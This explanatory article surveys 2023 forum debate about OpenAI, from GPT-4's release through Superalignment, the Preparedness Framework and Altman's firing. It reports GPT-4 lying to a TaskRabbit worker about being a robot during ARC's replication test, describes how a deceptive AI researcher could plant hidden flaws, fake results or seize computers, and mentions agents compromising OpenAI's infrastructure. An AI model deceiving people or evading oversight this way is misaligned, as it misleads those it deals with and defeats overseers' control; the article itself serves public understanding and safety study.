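# OpenAI on LessWrong and the EA Forum in 2023: from GPT-4 to the board crisis

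## The two forums, OpenAI's structure and the release of GPT-4

LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum) are public discussion sites where people worried about advanced AI argued about OpenAI throughout 2023. OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released its GPT-4 model that March, announced new safety teams in July and October, and in November fired and reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman, within a week. Forum members read the company's documents closely, often on the day of publication, and many of their judgements can now be checked against later events.

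Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, founded LessWrong in 2009 as a site about reasoning and the risks of advanced AI. The EA Forum serves effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good and counts AI risk among its main causes. Members of both sites vote posts and comments up or down, which gives each one a score called karma. Votes from members with high karma count for more than votes from newcomers, so scores give more weight to the opinions of established members.

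Some of the people posting had worked on the systems they were arguing about. Paul Christiano, who posted on LessWrong, had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI before founding the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit that tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities. Daniel Kokotajlo, another regular, worked at OpenAI, and the company's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists him among four people who worked on "acceleration forecasting".

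OpenAI started in 2015 as a charity. Training large models soon cost more than donors would give, so in 2019 the charity set up a subsidiary that could take money from investors, the largest of which became Microsoft. The charity capped investors' returns, and its board kept control of the subsidiary, including the power to hire and fire the chief executive. The directors had a duty to pursue OpenAI's mission of making artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans, benefit everyone. Altman argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that the cap removes an incentive to chase profit without limit and deploy something catastrophically dangerous.

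Altman had sent a draft of that essay to several critics and colleagues. The acknowledgements name Christiano, OpenAI directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, and Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group known for its pessimism about AI. Soares then published his line-by-line comments on both forums, next to the final wording. Several changes fit his objections. In the draft, Altman wrote that releasing weaker systems first would "avoid" a situation in which humanity gets one shot. Soares doubted this, and the published version has "minimize" instead. Soares also complained that capabilities were far ahead of alignment, and the published version has a new sentence about increasing the ratio of safety progress to capability progress.

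Other reviewers may have prompted the same edits. Soares thought that Altman had reworded sentences to accommodate more views without engaging with the arguments, and that OpenAI was "on track to get everyone killed". A commenter suggested that Altman may not have known Soares wanted a reply, because Soares had asked hardly any questions. Members of the forums could read the notes that Soares had given Altman on the draft.

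### ARC's test of GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. A LessWrong member linked the announcement that day and pointed to the system card, a 60-page document on the model's risks and the tests done before release, which OpenAI also appended to the technical report. The headline results were strong. On a simulated bar exam, for example, GPT-4 scored around the top tenth of test takers, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored around the bottom tenth. But much of the thread discussed a page and a half about ARC.

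ARC's evaluation team, ARC Evals, tested whether GPT-4 could gain resources and copy itself if left running on a rented server with a little money. Because a language model only returns text, the team put it inside a simple program that ran its text as commands and fed back the results. ARC described the method on 17 March in *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023), now on the site of its successor organisation, METR. Researchers gave the model the goal of gaining power and becoming hard to shut down, asked it for plans, and judged whether the plans could work. They then took it through the individual steps under supervision, sometimes fixing its mistakes by hand to see how close it had come to succeeding. For the harmful steps, they used consenting friends or role-playing staff, or told the model that a step had succeeded.

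In the episode that newspapers reported, GPT-4 needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out bots, and messaged a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment.

OpenAI reported that ARC had found the model "ineffective at autonomously replicating, acquiring resources, and avoiding being shut down". It also stated two limits that weaken this finding. ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further on these tasks), which a determined misuser with access to the weights would do. ARC also never had the final version, which could take in longer texts and in some cases solved problems better. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to repeat the experiments without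 these limits before anyone could reach a reliable judgement.

LessWrong members noticed the problem immediately. One thought the missing fine-tuning "pretty substantially undercuts the validity" of the test, and another, in a separate thread on ARC's work, argued that releasing a more capable version than the one ARC had examined defeated the purpose of testing. The release also fit poorly with Altman's statement three weeks earlier, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, that efforts like OpenAI's should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems. A commenter raised a less discussed question, how many prompts ARC had tried, because the first self-copying AI would probably have a malicious programmer steering it. ARC's team did not overstate the work, which a commenter familiar with it described as practice in building the capacity to run such evaluations, not yet as convincing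 evidence about dangerous capabilities.

Later results support the negative finding but don't settle it. In OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a newer model scored 0% over 100 trials on similar replication tasks, although it completed some of the substeps. But in the LessWrong discussion of *ARC Evals new report*, which covered a later round of tests, a commenter was surprised that GPT-4 had failed to count dogs in a picture stored on a server. The commenter gave ChatGPT the same task, with no special program around it and only the error messages as feedback, and got reasonable counts. The model might have improved in the meantime, but the program used in the tests might also have held it back, and a negative result on dangerous abilities is only as reliable as the effort to draw them out.

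The angrier dispute was about whether ARC should have run the test at all. Critics compared it to research that makes viruses more infectious. One said that nobody would spray a new strain of Ebola around an airport to find out whether it spreads, and that ARC had given a model of unknown abilities access to the internet and to people who did not know they were talking to a model. Others were disappointed in ARC in particular, writing that it was a group from their own circle and that they had expected more paranoia from it than from Microsoft.

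The main reply came from a commenter who put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at around 80%. The commenter pointed out that OpenAI's employees, Microsoft and other customers had been talking to the model before ARC did, with fewer precautions, and that the public would have it within weeks. The model also had no direct access to anyone on TaskRabbit, because an ARC employee copied its messages into the chat and could have withheld any of them. The commenter put the chance of an ARC test starting a catastrophe at far less than 1%, and the chance of ARC's testing one day preventing one at more than 1%. Someone writing as a member of ARC also said that deploying the model and training the next one posed a much larger risk than the evaluation.

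The critic was not satisfied, and asked how an employee would know which message to hold back if people cannot follow a very capable system's plans. The reply was that a model able to fool ARC's staff would already have fooled someone less careful. That is convincing for GPT-4, because so many people had used it before the test. But it would not justify a test run before anyone else has access, which is when a test is most useful, so the critic was right to worry about precedent here.

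ARC Evals became the independent organisation METR in December 2023 and went on to test later models from OpenAI and other developers.

### The forecasts about racing

In section 2.12 of the GPT-4 system card, published on launch day, OpenAI wrote that it worried about "racing dynamics", in which competing developers lower safety standards and develop powerful AI sooner. It recruited forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions and asked them how changes in the timing, publicity and commercial strategy of GPT-4's release would affect this risk. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce it, as would a quieter launch than GPT-3's. A separate OpenAI analysis concluded that GPT-4 would affect other countries mostly by increasing demand for competitors' products.

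OpenAI did not wait the further six months. It held a live demonstration on YouTube and opened the model to paying ChatGPT users. OpenAI justified the publicity in the system card by saying that recent launches had shown that keeping quiet achieves little when anyone can easily try a new ability. ChatGPT, released with little fanfare in November 2022, is the obvious example. The system card gives no reason for rejecting the delay. A LessWrong commenter who went through the passage line by line marked the missing explanation with question marks, then guessed that OpenAI saw little benefit in waiting longer after so many months of preparation. Outsiders cannot check this guess because OpenAI published the direction of the forecasts but not their size.

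The same commenter then made a correction in OpenAI's favour. OpenAI reported eight months of safety research before launch in the system card as first published, and the commenter had since noticed a sentence on the second page that dated the end of training to August 2022. OpenAI had therefore had a finished model, or at least one past its main training stage, since before ChatGPT came out. Others in the thread replied that this did not show OpenAI had delayed the release to slow the race. The company may have needed those months for fine-tuning and testing regardless of what the forecasters said.

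The figure varied. On launch day the software developer Simon Willison (2023), in *Tuesday, 14th March 2023*, quoted a line from OpenAI's announcement that put the alignment work at six months. Later versions of OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* also give six months in the acceleration passage, with a new footnote saying that some safety work had begun earlier. Early August to mid-March is a little over seven months. The discrepancy is minor, but it concerned the only number OpenAI offered as proof that it had taken racing seriously.

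Rivals were releasing and announcing AI products anyway. An EA Forum commenter noted that three prominent language models had appeared on 14 March. Zvi Mowshowitz recorded in *AI #4* that Microsoft and Google both announced plans that week to put generative AI throughout their office software. None of this shows what a September launch would have changed, and the forecasts remain untestable. The LessWrong complaint was narrower and still holds. OpenAI had commissioned advice on a risk it called particularly important, and it released the model without saying why it had set half of that advice aside.

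### Calibration after post-training

A forecaster is well calibrated if things they give an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. OpenAI tested GPT-4's calibration on a subset of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, by comparing the probability the model assigned to each option, A to D, with how often options given that probability were correct. The match was close after pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text, but much worse after post-training, in which human ratings steer the model towards preferred answers.

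One LessWrong commenter found this "weird and concerning", and another suspected that OpenAI was unwittingly training the model to lie. In their view, answers get higher ratings when they look helpful, and confident answers look helpful, so the method meant to make the model behave better had made it less honest. A third listed the result as a bad sign for alignment in general.

Christiano thought they had misread the graph. If the model's information gives answer A an 80% chance of being right and answer B 20%, a user wants to hear A every time, or better, "probably A", rather than B a fifth of the time. The arithmetic of the two training stages supports his view. If raters give one point for a correct answer, always saying A earns 0.8 points on average, while saying A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Training on ratings therefore pushes the probability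 of saying A towards 100%. Pre-training scores the model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that came next, and that score is highest on average when the model gives A a probability of exactly 0.8. So the graph can show worse calibration even when what the model has learned about A and B stays the same. According to OpenAI's caption, the probabilities came from the model's internal output scores. Some commenters had supposed that OpenAI asked the model in words how sure it was, which would have been a different test.

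This rebuts the charge of lying, at least as far as the graph goes, but something useful may still have been lost. A commenter replied to Christiano that a training objective could reward honest probabilities on plain factual questions, and that being able to read those probabilities directly would be useful. Christiano agreed that the learned reward probably does not encourage honest probabilities, even when someone asks the model to state its uncertainty. Another commenter pointed out that the damage was much greater for options rated at 60% to 90% than for those at 10% to 40%, which the simple argument does not explain.

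Mowshowitz thought that pattern resembled the human tendency to sort probabilities into a few rough categories such as "unlikely" and "probably". He predicted that post-training would turn out to strengthen other human biases too, such as the sunk-cost fallacy. He proposed having the post-trained model write candidate answers and the original model rate how likely each was to be true.

### The details OpenAI withheld

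OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, its hardware, the amount of computation, the data and the training method, citing competition and safety. Earlier GPT papers had given much more detail, and one commenter quoted the report's paragraph about the omissions with the remark "You couldn't make it up."

Others on LessWrong were pleased by the secrecy. "Wow, that's good, right?" wrote one. Many in the community thought OpenAI's founding promise of openness had been a mistake. Those who welcomed the secrecy reasoned that publishing how a model was built helps rivals catch up, and that secrecy by the leading company might become a norm. Sceptics expected the facts to leak within weeks or months, or outsiders to infer them. The best reply was that a firm deciding whether to spend a billion dollars on a rival model would gain little from an informed guess about which published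 techniques OpenAI had used, while exact formulas, and especially a list of what had failed, might let a competitor start months or years sooner.

OpenAI did disclose that it had accurately predicted one part of the outcome, GPT-4's final error at predicting text, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. It fitted their results with a curve of the form L(C) = aCᵇ + c, where L is the error, C is the computation used in training, and a, b and c are constants. Mowshowitz took the accurate prediction as a good sign. He supposed that OpenAI had chosen predictable methods over possibly stronger ones, though he allowed that it may have done so to save money on a very large run.

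The thread also produced a fair estimate of the computation. A commenter took a bank analyst's figure of 25,000 A100 chips, each able to perform about 300 trillion operations a second (300 teraflop/s), assumed that the run used half of that capacity, and allowed 90 days. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so

25,000 × (3 × 10¹⁴) × 0.5 × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

The commenter put that at almost ten times the computation used to train PaLM, Google's largest language model at the time. The least certain input was the length of the training run, which another member argued was six months or more. That would double the total. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computation used to train AI models, later estimated about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. The commenter's estimate was about 40% higher, a gap that would close if the chips were assumed to run at 36% of capacity instead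 of 50%.

Guesses about the model's size were less reliable. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. One commenter's guess of 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens gives 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The person who had made the computation estimate preferred 200 to 300 billion parameters and 3 to 5 trillion tokens, which gives less than a third of that person's own total. Despite the secrecy, outsiders could estimate the scale of the training run much better than they could work out the model's design.

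### The EA Forum's thread

LessWrong had several discussions going by then. *GPT-4* (Robert_AIZI, 2023), posted on 15 March, summarized the known facts and has 40 karma and 29 comments. One comment, with 13 karma, disputed its claim that progress was not slowing. On the EA Forum, Lizka opened a short thread on the release, which drew 18 comments, and directed readers to LessWrong for the fuller discussion. Commenters on the EA Forum thread asked why GPT-4 had not improved on the English literature exam, and whether it could plan a drive from Boston to Portland, Maine, that avoids New Hampshire (possible by a long detour through Vermont and Quebec).

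The longest comment by far was about ethics review and informed consent, which the main LessWrong thread had barely discussed. The commenter, an academic at an American university, wrote that a behavioural experiment there on even ten people would need approval from an ethics board. The academic argued that OpenAI was collecting detailed conversations from over 100 million users, including some about their illnesses, and drawing general lessons from the data without such a review or real informed consent. They suggested that an honest consent form would warn users that their data might help build systems that could take their jobs or endanger humanity.

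The legal argument is weak. The federal rules on human subjects apply mainly to research with federal funding or oversight, and the commenter wrote only that OpenAI might have broken them if it had ever taken federal money. The comment also cited the American health-privacy statute, which binds doctors, insurers and their contractors, but not everyone who hears about a person's diagnosis. The ethical question was better than it may have looked to readers focused on self-copying software. The argument about consent on LessWrong had concerned a TaskRabbit worker who did not know that a machine was writing the messages, while the academic was asking about everyone who used the product.

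## Superalignment in July and Preparedness from October

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a research team with a four-year goal of solving the core technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than humans. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, would lead it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI also promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date".

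OpenAI wrote that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and could cause human extinction, and that it did not know how to control such a system. Its existing method, training on human ratings, works only while people can judge what the model produces. OpenAI therefore planned to build an "automated alignment researcher" of roughly human ability, run it on vast amounts of compute, and have it work out how to align more capable systems.

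### The three steps of the plan

Leike explained the plan that summer in a podcast interview, Filan's *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. The team would first use scalable oversight, in which AI systems help humans evaluate other AI systems, to train a model on work that people struggle to judge. In a simple case, one model writes code, another points out a bug, and a person who would have missed the bug confirms it. The team also wanted to study generalization, meaning whether a model trained on problems that people can check behaves as well on problems they can't.

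A model's critiques are useful to a human judge only if they include the flaws the model can detect. Leike proposed to measure this by planting flaws in good answers. Researchers would train one copy of a model to distinguish the flawed answers from the originals, and prompt another copy to write ordinary critiques. If the trained copy detected 90% of the flaws but the critiques mentioned only 60%, the judge would not be told about some flaws the model could detect. OpenAI had found a surprisingly small gap in earlier tests, though the gap did not shrink with larger models.

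The next step was validation, in which the team would automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of problems in a model's internal workings. Leike wanted to keep these checks out of the training process so that they would give independent evidence of whether a model was honest or only pretending to be. The work on internals was at an early stage. OpenAI had used GPT-4 to explain what individual neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller model, respond to, and Leike said that most of the explanations weren't very good.

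Finally, the team would train misaligned models on purpose and see whether its methods caught them. Leike suggested harmless secret goals, such as getting a person to say a certain catchphrase. Some LessWrong members worried that a misaligned model could escape, and compared the plan to virus research, as critics had done with ARC's test of GPT-4. One commenter replied that a new virus probably won't exist unless a laboratory makes it, whereas they expected companies to produce misaligned AI by default. That is a good reason to practise detection on weak models, but it becomes less convincing as the test models become more capable.

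Leike wanted the alignment techniques chosen by mid-2025 and the automated researcher mostly finished by mid-2026, leaving a year to work on aligning superintelligence. He told Filan that GPT-4 was not smart enough to be much use, so the schedule also depended on better models. If the team missed its goal, it would have to tell the public.

### Debate, decomposition and obfuscated arguments

Leike also answered questions on LessWrong, where Wei Dai, a longtime member, asked whether OpenAI was relying on two older families of ideas, debate and decomposition. In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judges between them. Decomposition breaks a hard question into smaller ones that people or weaker models can handle. Christiano's version of decomposition, iterated distillation and amplification, trains a new model to reproduce the combined result and then repeats the process.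 Dai had the impression that outside interest in both ideas had faded after researchers discovered the "obfuscated arguments problem".

Barnes and Christiano had described this problem in *Debate update*, after running debates with people as both debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error somewhere in it, and neither side knew where. Their example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number set as a factoring challenge. The honest debater uses a reliable test to prove that the number has prime factors. The dishonest one picks some number X and asserts that there is no factor below X and none above it. At least one assertion is false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing roughly where the factors lie. The dishonest debater can keep splitting the range, and nearly every piece the judge inspects will be correct.

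Random checking doesn't help much. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, a judge who inspects 20 of them has a 2% chance of finding the error. The honest debater's proof may be just as long, so the judge can't identify the liar by length. Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could probably spot the false argument in the RSA case, because the two arguments look so different. They had more trouble with ordinary physics questions, where they could build false arguments they couldn't distinguish from honest ones.

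Leike replied that there had never been good reason to think these methods would scale indefinitely, and that they only had to work for tasks such as alignment research. He expected to rely heavily on scalable oversight to align a roughly human-level automated researcher, and on generalization, interpretability and adversarial testing for the rest. Christiano agreed that debate and decomposition would probably not scale indefinitely without major conceptual progress, but he saw little sign yet of a practical problem for systems modestly smarter than people.

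Christiano may have differed from Leike on what the human should judge. If an AI system runs experiments for a laboratory and an overseer has to approve each experiment's plan, the system can use only ideas that the overseer understands, and it falls behind systems without that restriction. If the overseer scores the results, the system can pursue ideas nobody else understands, but it can also earn a high score by faking the results or seizing the computers that record them. Christiano leaned towards judging proposals, and understood Leike to see a larger role for judging results. Neither danger seemed large to Christiano at the time, and he expected real systems to combine the two approaches. Leike partly addressed the danger of falling behind by arguing that an in-house research assistant doesn't have to compete in a market, so OpenAI could accept a less capable one that it trusted more.

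### Checking research against producing it

The central objection, which one commenter posted on both forums, was that safely directing a superintelligent system at the alignment problem is "an alignment-complete problem", meaning that anyone able to do it has already solved alignment. The reply on LessWrong was that this doesn't follow if checking a proposal is easier than producing one and human-level intelligence is enough to produce good proposals.

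Leike had argued for this reply in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, citing peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, among other examples. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing it about 12, yet two separate committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the Superalignment plan at length on LessWrong, called that figure terrible. In every disagreement one committee is wrong, so at least 11.5% of the decisions were mistakes. The figure is also less impressive because committees reject most papers and so often agree by chance. If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would agree 0.25² + 0.75² = 62.5% of the time.

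The more serious difficulty is deception. Training a system to produce research that looks promising to reviewers also rewards research that fools them, an objection already raised in a LessWrong thread on Leike's earlier essay *A minimal viable product for alignment*. Leike conceded much of this. For example, he wrote, a malicious system could plant a hidden flaw in a model by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know the trick would miss it. He added that if reviewers can't safely run a piece of code, rewriting it from scratch may be easier than finding what is wrong with it.

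So the reply holds for honest mistakes and for work that people can check mechanically, such as a formal proof, but it fails where the author is dishonest and cleverer than the reviewer. OpenAI's plan avoided that case at the start by aiming for a human-level researcher. A commenter under Mowshowitz's post argued that such a system would struggle to lie consistently or to coordinate its lies across many copies. Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, accepted that a human-level system is easier to align and asked how OpenAI would keep it at human level. Leike's answer to Filan was to measure dangerous skills, such as deceiving people and copying itself out of the company, and compare them with how much the system helped. The commenter who made the central objection thought that a million fast copies would amount to a superintelligence, whatever one copy could do.

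Mowshowitz praised the resources, OpenAI's frankness about the danger and its willingness to change course, but he was "deeply, deeply skeptical" of the plan. He expected errors to build up, as in a game of telephone, if one system aligned a second, which aligned a third. He bet against the team on a prediction market, where the price of a bet serves as a probability, though he wrote that even a 15% chance of outright success would be amazingly good. He mainly feared that OpenAI would wrongly believe it had succeeded and go ahead.

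An EA Forum commenter was much harsher, calling the effort "cynical PR window-dressing". The commenter argued that an ethical company would stop making its systems more capable until it had solved alignment, while this plan gave OpenAI an excuse to build a human-level AI in the name of safety. One person answered that a system could be good at alignment research without being generally intelligent, as chess programs are good at chess. Another found it hard to imagine a less narrow job than alignment research, but defended OpenAI's reasoning about a pause, arguing that less careful developers would continue and that nobody could design a safe system without experimenting on real ones.

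On Twitter, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, predicted that the team would end up doing only commercially useful work. Leike replied that some of the team's work, such as scalable oversight, would be useful right away, but that most of it probably would not.

### The compute pledge and the end of the team

Many readers took the 20% pledge as the best evidence that OpenAI was serious. Leike thought it was probably more than humanity had spent on alignment research in total. But the pledge was for "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", which left out any compute OpenAI secured after July 2023. If OpenAI had 100 units by then, for example, the pledge would cover 20 units, or only 2% of the total if it later grew to 1,000. An EA Forum commenter pointed this out at the time. Others still read the phrase as a fifth of everything OpenAI expected to have over the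 four years, and a member of the new team wrote on Twitter of 20% of "all of OpenAI's compute".

The team published its first major result in December 2023. To simulate humans supervising something smarter than themselves, it fine-tuned GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2. GPT-4 did better than the weaker model, and with an adjusted training method it came close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks. Mowshowitz had written in July that his first step would be to try using a weaker system to align a stronger one.

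OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it, when Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other. OpenAI moved the roughly 25 remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team, who said it never received anything close to a fifth of even the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. Managers repeatedly turned down its requests for extra chips. One source said that OpenAI had never told the team how to calculate the 20%, so the company could have meant 5% a year, or a small amount at first and most of it in the fourth year. The team did not last until the fourth year. Most of the sources thought the shortage had worsened after November, when Sutskever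 lost his influence by voting to fire Altman, but one said it had been there from the start. The sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn, but Leike's public complaint supports their account.

This makes the EA Forum charge seem more justified than it did in July 2023, at least as a judgement of the company. It was unfair to the researchers, who did the kind of work they had announced. Habryka's prediction also looks wrong, since an experiment with a GPT-2-level teacher had no obvious commercial use.

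OpenAI kept the idea of an automated researcher. In October 2025, as The Decoder reported, Sutskever's successor Jakub Pachocki set a goal of an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully autonomous researcher by March 2028. The second date is about 20 months later than Leike had hoped. OpenAI listed the automated researcher among its three main goals in June 2026. That September, it reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the intern stage, meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and they had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

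The purpose has also widened, as OpenAI now wants one system to advance both deep learning and alignment. Critics had expected this in 2023, when they said that an AI able to do alignment research could equally well make AI more capable. Leike had conceded this point to Filan but argued that alignment would benefit more because it was the smaller field. Fortune (2026) reported that many safety experts fear AI that designs its own successors. OpenAI itself wrote that it does not yet know how to get all the way there safely and cannot assume that alignment will keep pace.

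### The Preparedness team and its framework

On 26 October 2023 OpenAI announced another team, Preparedness, led by Aleksander Madry, a computer scientist at MIT. While Superalignment worked on systems that did not exist yet, Preparedness would test the models OpenAI was building, forecast what they might soon be able to do, and protect against catastrophic risks in four categories: persuasion tailored to individuals; cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and AI systems that copy themselves and adapt.

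The news drew only a small thread on LessWrong. On the EA Forum, someone asked whether the team could ever make OpenAI stop, and later noted that the question was still unanswered.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), published on 18 December, contained a partial answer. It was OpenAI's counterpart to a responsible scaling policy (RSP), a developer's public rule that ties further training or release to the results of danger tests. ARC Evals had proposed such policies in September, and Anthropic, a rival company founded by former OpenAI staff, had published one the same month. OpenAI's Preparedness team could recommend a stop but not order one. It reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which advised the company's leaders. The leaders made the decision, and the board could overrule them.

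A hypothetical example shows how the rules worked. OpenAI tests a model when its effective training compute, a measure that also counts improvements in method, has doubled since the last tests. Testers fine-tune the model for misuse, to see the worst it can do, and score it Low, Medium, High or Critical in each category. Suppose it scores Medium in everything except cybersecurity, where it scores High because it can find and exploit valuable flaws in well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI must then tighten security against theft of the model. It also adds safeguards and tests again. OpenAI may continue developing the model if the score is still High, but may release it only if the safeguards bring the score down to Medium.

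Training continues, and after another doubling the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in any software, unaided. This puts its score at Critical, so OpenAI has to stop developing it until safeguards bring the score down to High.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, wrote on LessWrong that it was "a good day for AI safety". He liked that OpenAI had tied specific actions to test results in advance, and that the board could overrule management. A day later he mostly retracted the praise. After looking harder at the thresholds, he thought a system could plausibly kill everyone without reaching Critical in any category. To be Critical in persuasion, for example, a model had to be able to convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. He still preferred the framework to having none.

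He was right about the thresholds. The framework let OpenAI keep developing a model rated High for autonomy, even though such a model could already do open-ended research on OpenAI's own code that would be a significant step towards improving itself. Stein-Perlman also noticed that "deployment" seemed to mean only release to outsiders, so the ban on deploying a High model would not cover use by OpenAI's own staff. Another commenter thought the framework could be worse than no plan if the safeguards amounted to retraining a model until it stopped failing the tests.

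OpenAI rewrote the *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. It kept only the High and Critical levels, dropped persuasion from the tracked categories, and said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The new version requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks of a Critical model during development. It also adds written reports on whether each model's safeguards work. The company's leaders, overseen by a board committee, can still reject the advisory group's recommendations. In May 2026, when it published a separate document for new laws in California and the European Union, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach.

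In the 2023 thread, a commenter had suggested betting on whether OpenAI would ever publicly pause a model because of a High or Critical score. The closest case came in August 2026. OpenAI had already halted some training for two weeks in July, after discovering that its AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. OpenAI reported that on 7 August it restricted work on its Astra model to more secure computers, because of preliminary evidence that the model might have Critical cyber abilities. Over the following week, the computing power going to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training work OpenAI tracked. Researchers moved to other models, whose share of the chips rose enough to make up about 85% of the drop, so the framework hardly slowed OpenAI's training as a whole.

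## The firing and return of Altman: what the forums inferred and what later evidence shows

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, three weeks after the company announced the Preparedness team. The directors wrote that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that they had lost confidence in his leadership. They gave no examples, and forum members spent the next few days trying to work out what he had concealed and from whom.

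### From 17 to 22 November

Four of the six board members dismissed Altman over a video call: Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. The other two members were Altman himself and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The four also removed Brockman as chairman and from the board, but hoped to keep him as an employee. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI: Facts from a Weekend* (2023), she had learned of the plan the night before, and Microsoft had one minute's warning. Brockman resigned, followed by three senior researchers, including Madry, who had only just started leading Preparedness.

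Investors and executives spent the weekend pressing the board to resign and bring Altman back. The board let their Saturday and Sunday deadlines pass. On Sunday Altman visited the office and posted a picture of his visitor's badge. Murati was trying to rehire him, but that night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming company Twitch.

Early on Monday 20 November, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory there. A few hours later, Sutskever wrote on Twitter that he deeply regretted taking part in the board's actions. He also signed a letter in which 505 of about 770 employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the whole board resigned and reinstated him. About 650 had later signed. On the night of 21 to 22 November, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman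 to return under a new board made up of former Salesforce co-head Bret Taylor, economist Larry Summers, and D'Angelo, the only existing director to stay.

Forum members followed the events almost hour by hour. Larks (2023) posted the board's statement on the EA Forum on Friday afternoon in *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI*, and a LessWrong member updated their own post about a dozen times, ending with "total chaos". Members also watched the prediction market Manifold. One cited prices of 50% for Altman's return and 38% for his starting another AI company. According to a LessWrong commenter, the odds of his return fell below 10% at the low point. Jonas Vollmer opened a market on how people would see the firing a year later. Another member preferred it to the "chaotic" markets on why the firing had happened.

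Mowshowitz tried to separate facts from interpretation with a numbered list of what people knew "for sure, or at least close to sure". It was the most useful summary of the weekend, but it didn't fully separate the two. He listed as known that the board felt Altman was moving too fast and worrying too little about safety. A LessWrong commenter who had seen almost nothing concrete asked whether anyone had proof of that.

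### Safety, commercial speed and dishonesty

Just over an hour after Larks's post, Jackson Wagner asked whether the directors most sympathetic to EA had acted to make OpenAI more careful. Some evidence suggested they had. Sutskever led Superalignment with Leike, two of the other directors had ties to EA, and journalists reported that employees had been arguing about whether the company was developing AI safely enough. Sutskever told staff that the board was doing its duty to the nonprofit's mission.

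A commenter called JWS thought safety was the most likely reason for the firing, but found it "really strange" that the board's statement didn't reflect it. Ben Chancey replied that the statement could be consistent with a safety motive if Altman had been dishonest about his safety commitments. Lukas Gloor suggested that Altman might have reassured worried colleagues by promising to take precautions later, and then never taken them. They could reasonably have lost trust in him but would have struggled to prove anything, because he could always answer that he was still going to do it.

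Two statements then seemed to rule out safety as the reason for the firing. On Saturday Brad Lightcap, an OpenAI executive, told employees that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or the company's safety practices, and called it "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board". Lightcap was not a director and soon signed the letter against the board. Shear's statement carried more weight, since the board had hired him. He wrote that he had checked the reasoning behind the firing before taking the job, and that the board had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety". One EA Forum member said their earlier theory had been demolished. A LessWrong commenter argued that Shear would have left out the word "specific" if safety had played no part.

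A related theory was that Altman had been turning research into products too quickly. Some of the support came from an anonymous Reddit user who claimed to be "close to the situation" and wrote that Altman had ignored engineers' warnings about rushed releases, and that his plan for a store selling customised versions of ChatGPT had "crossed a line". Minh Nguyen copied the comment to the EA Forum, calling it speculation but plausible. Chris Leong read the user's other comments and thought they didn't sound like someone in that position. Readers on LessWrong were also suspicious, and one said the comment read like propaganda. The journalist Kara Swisher reported a similar story from unnamed sources and also described the store's introduction as a turning point. Shear's statement also counted against this theory, because he wrote that he would not have taken the job without the board's support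 for selling OpenAI's models.

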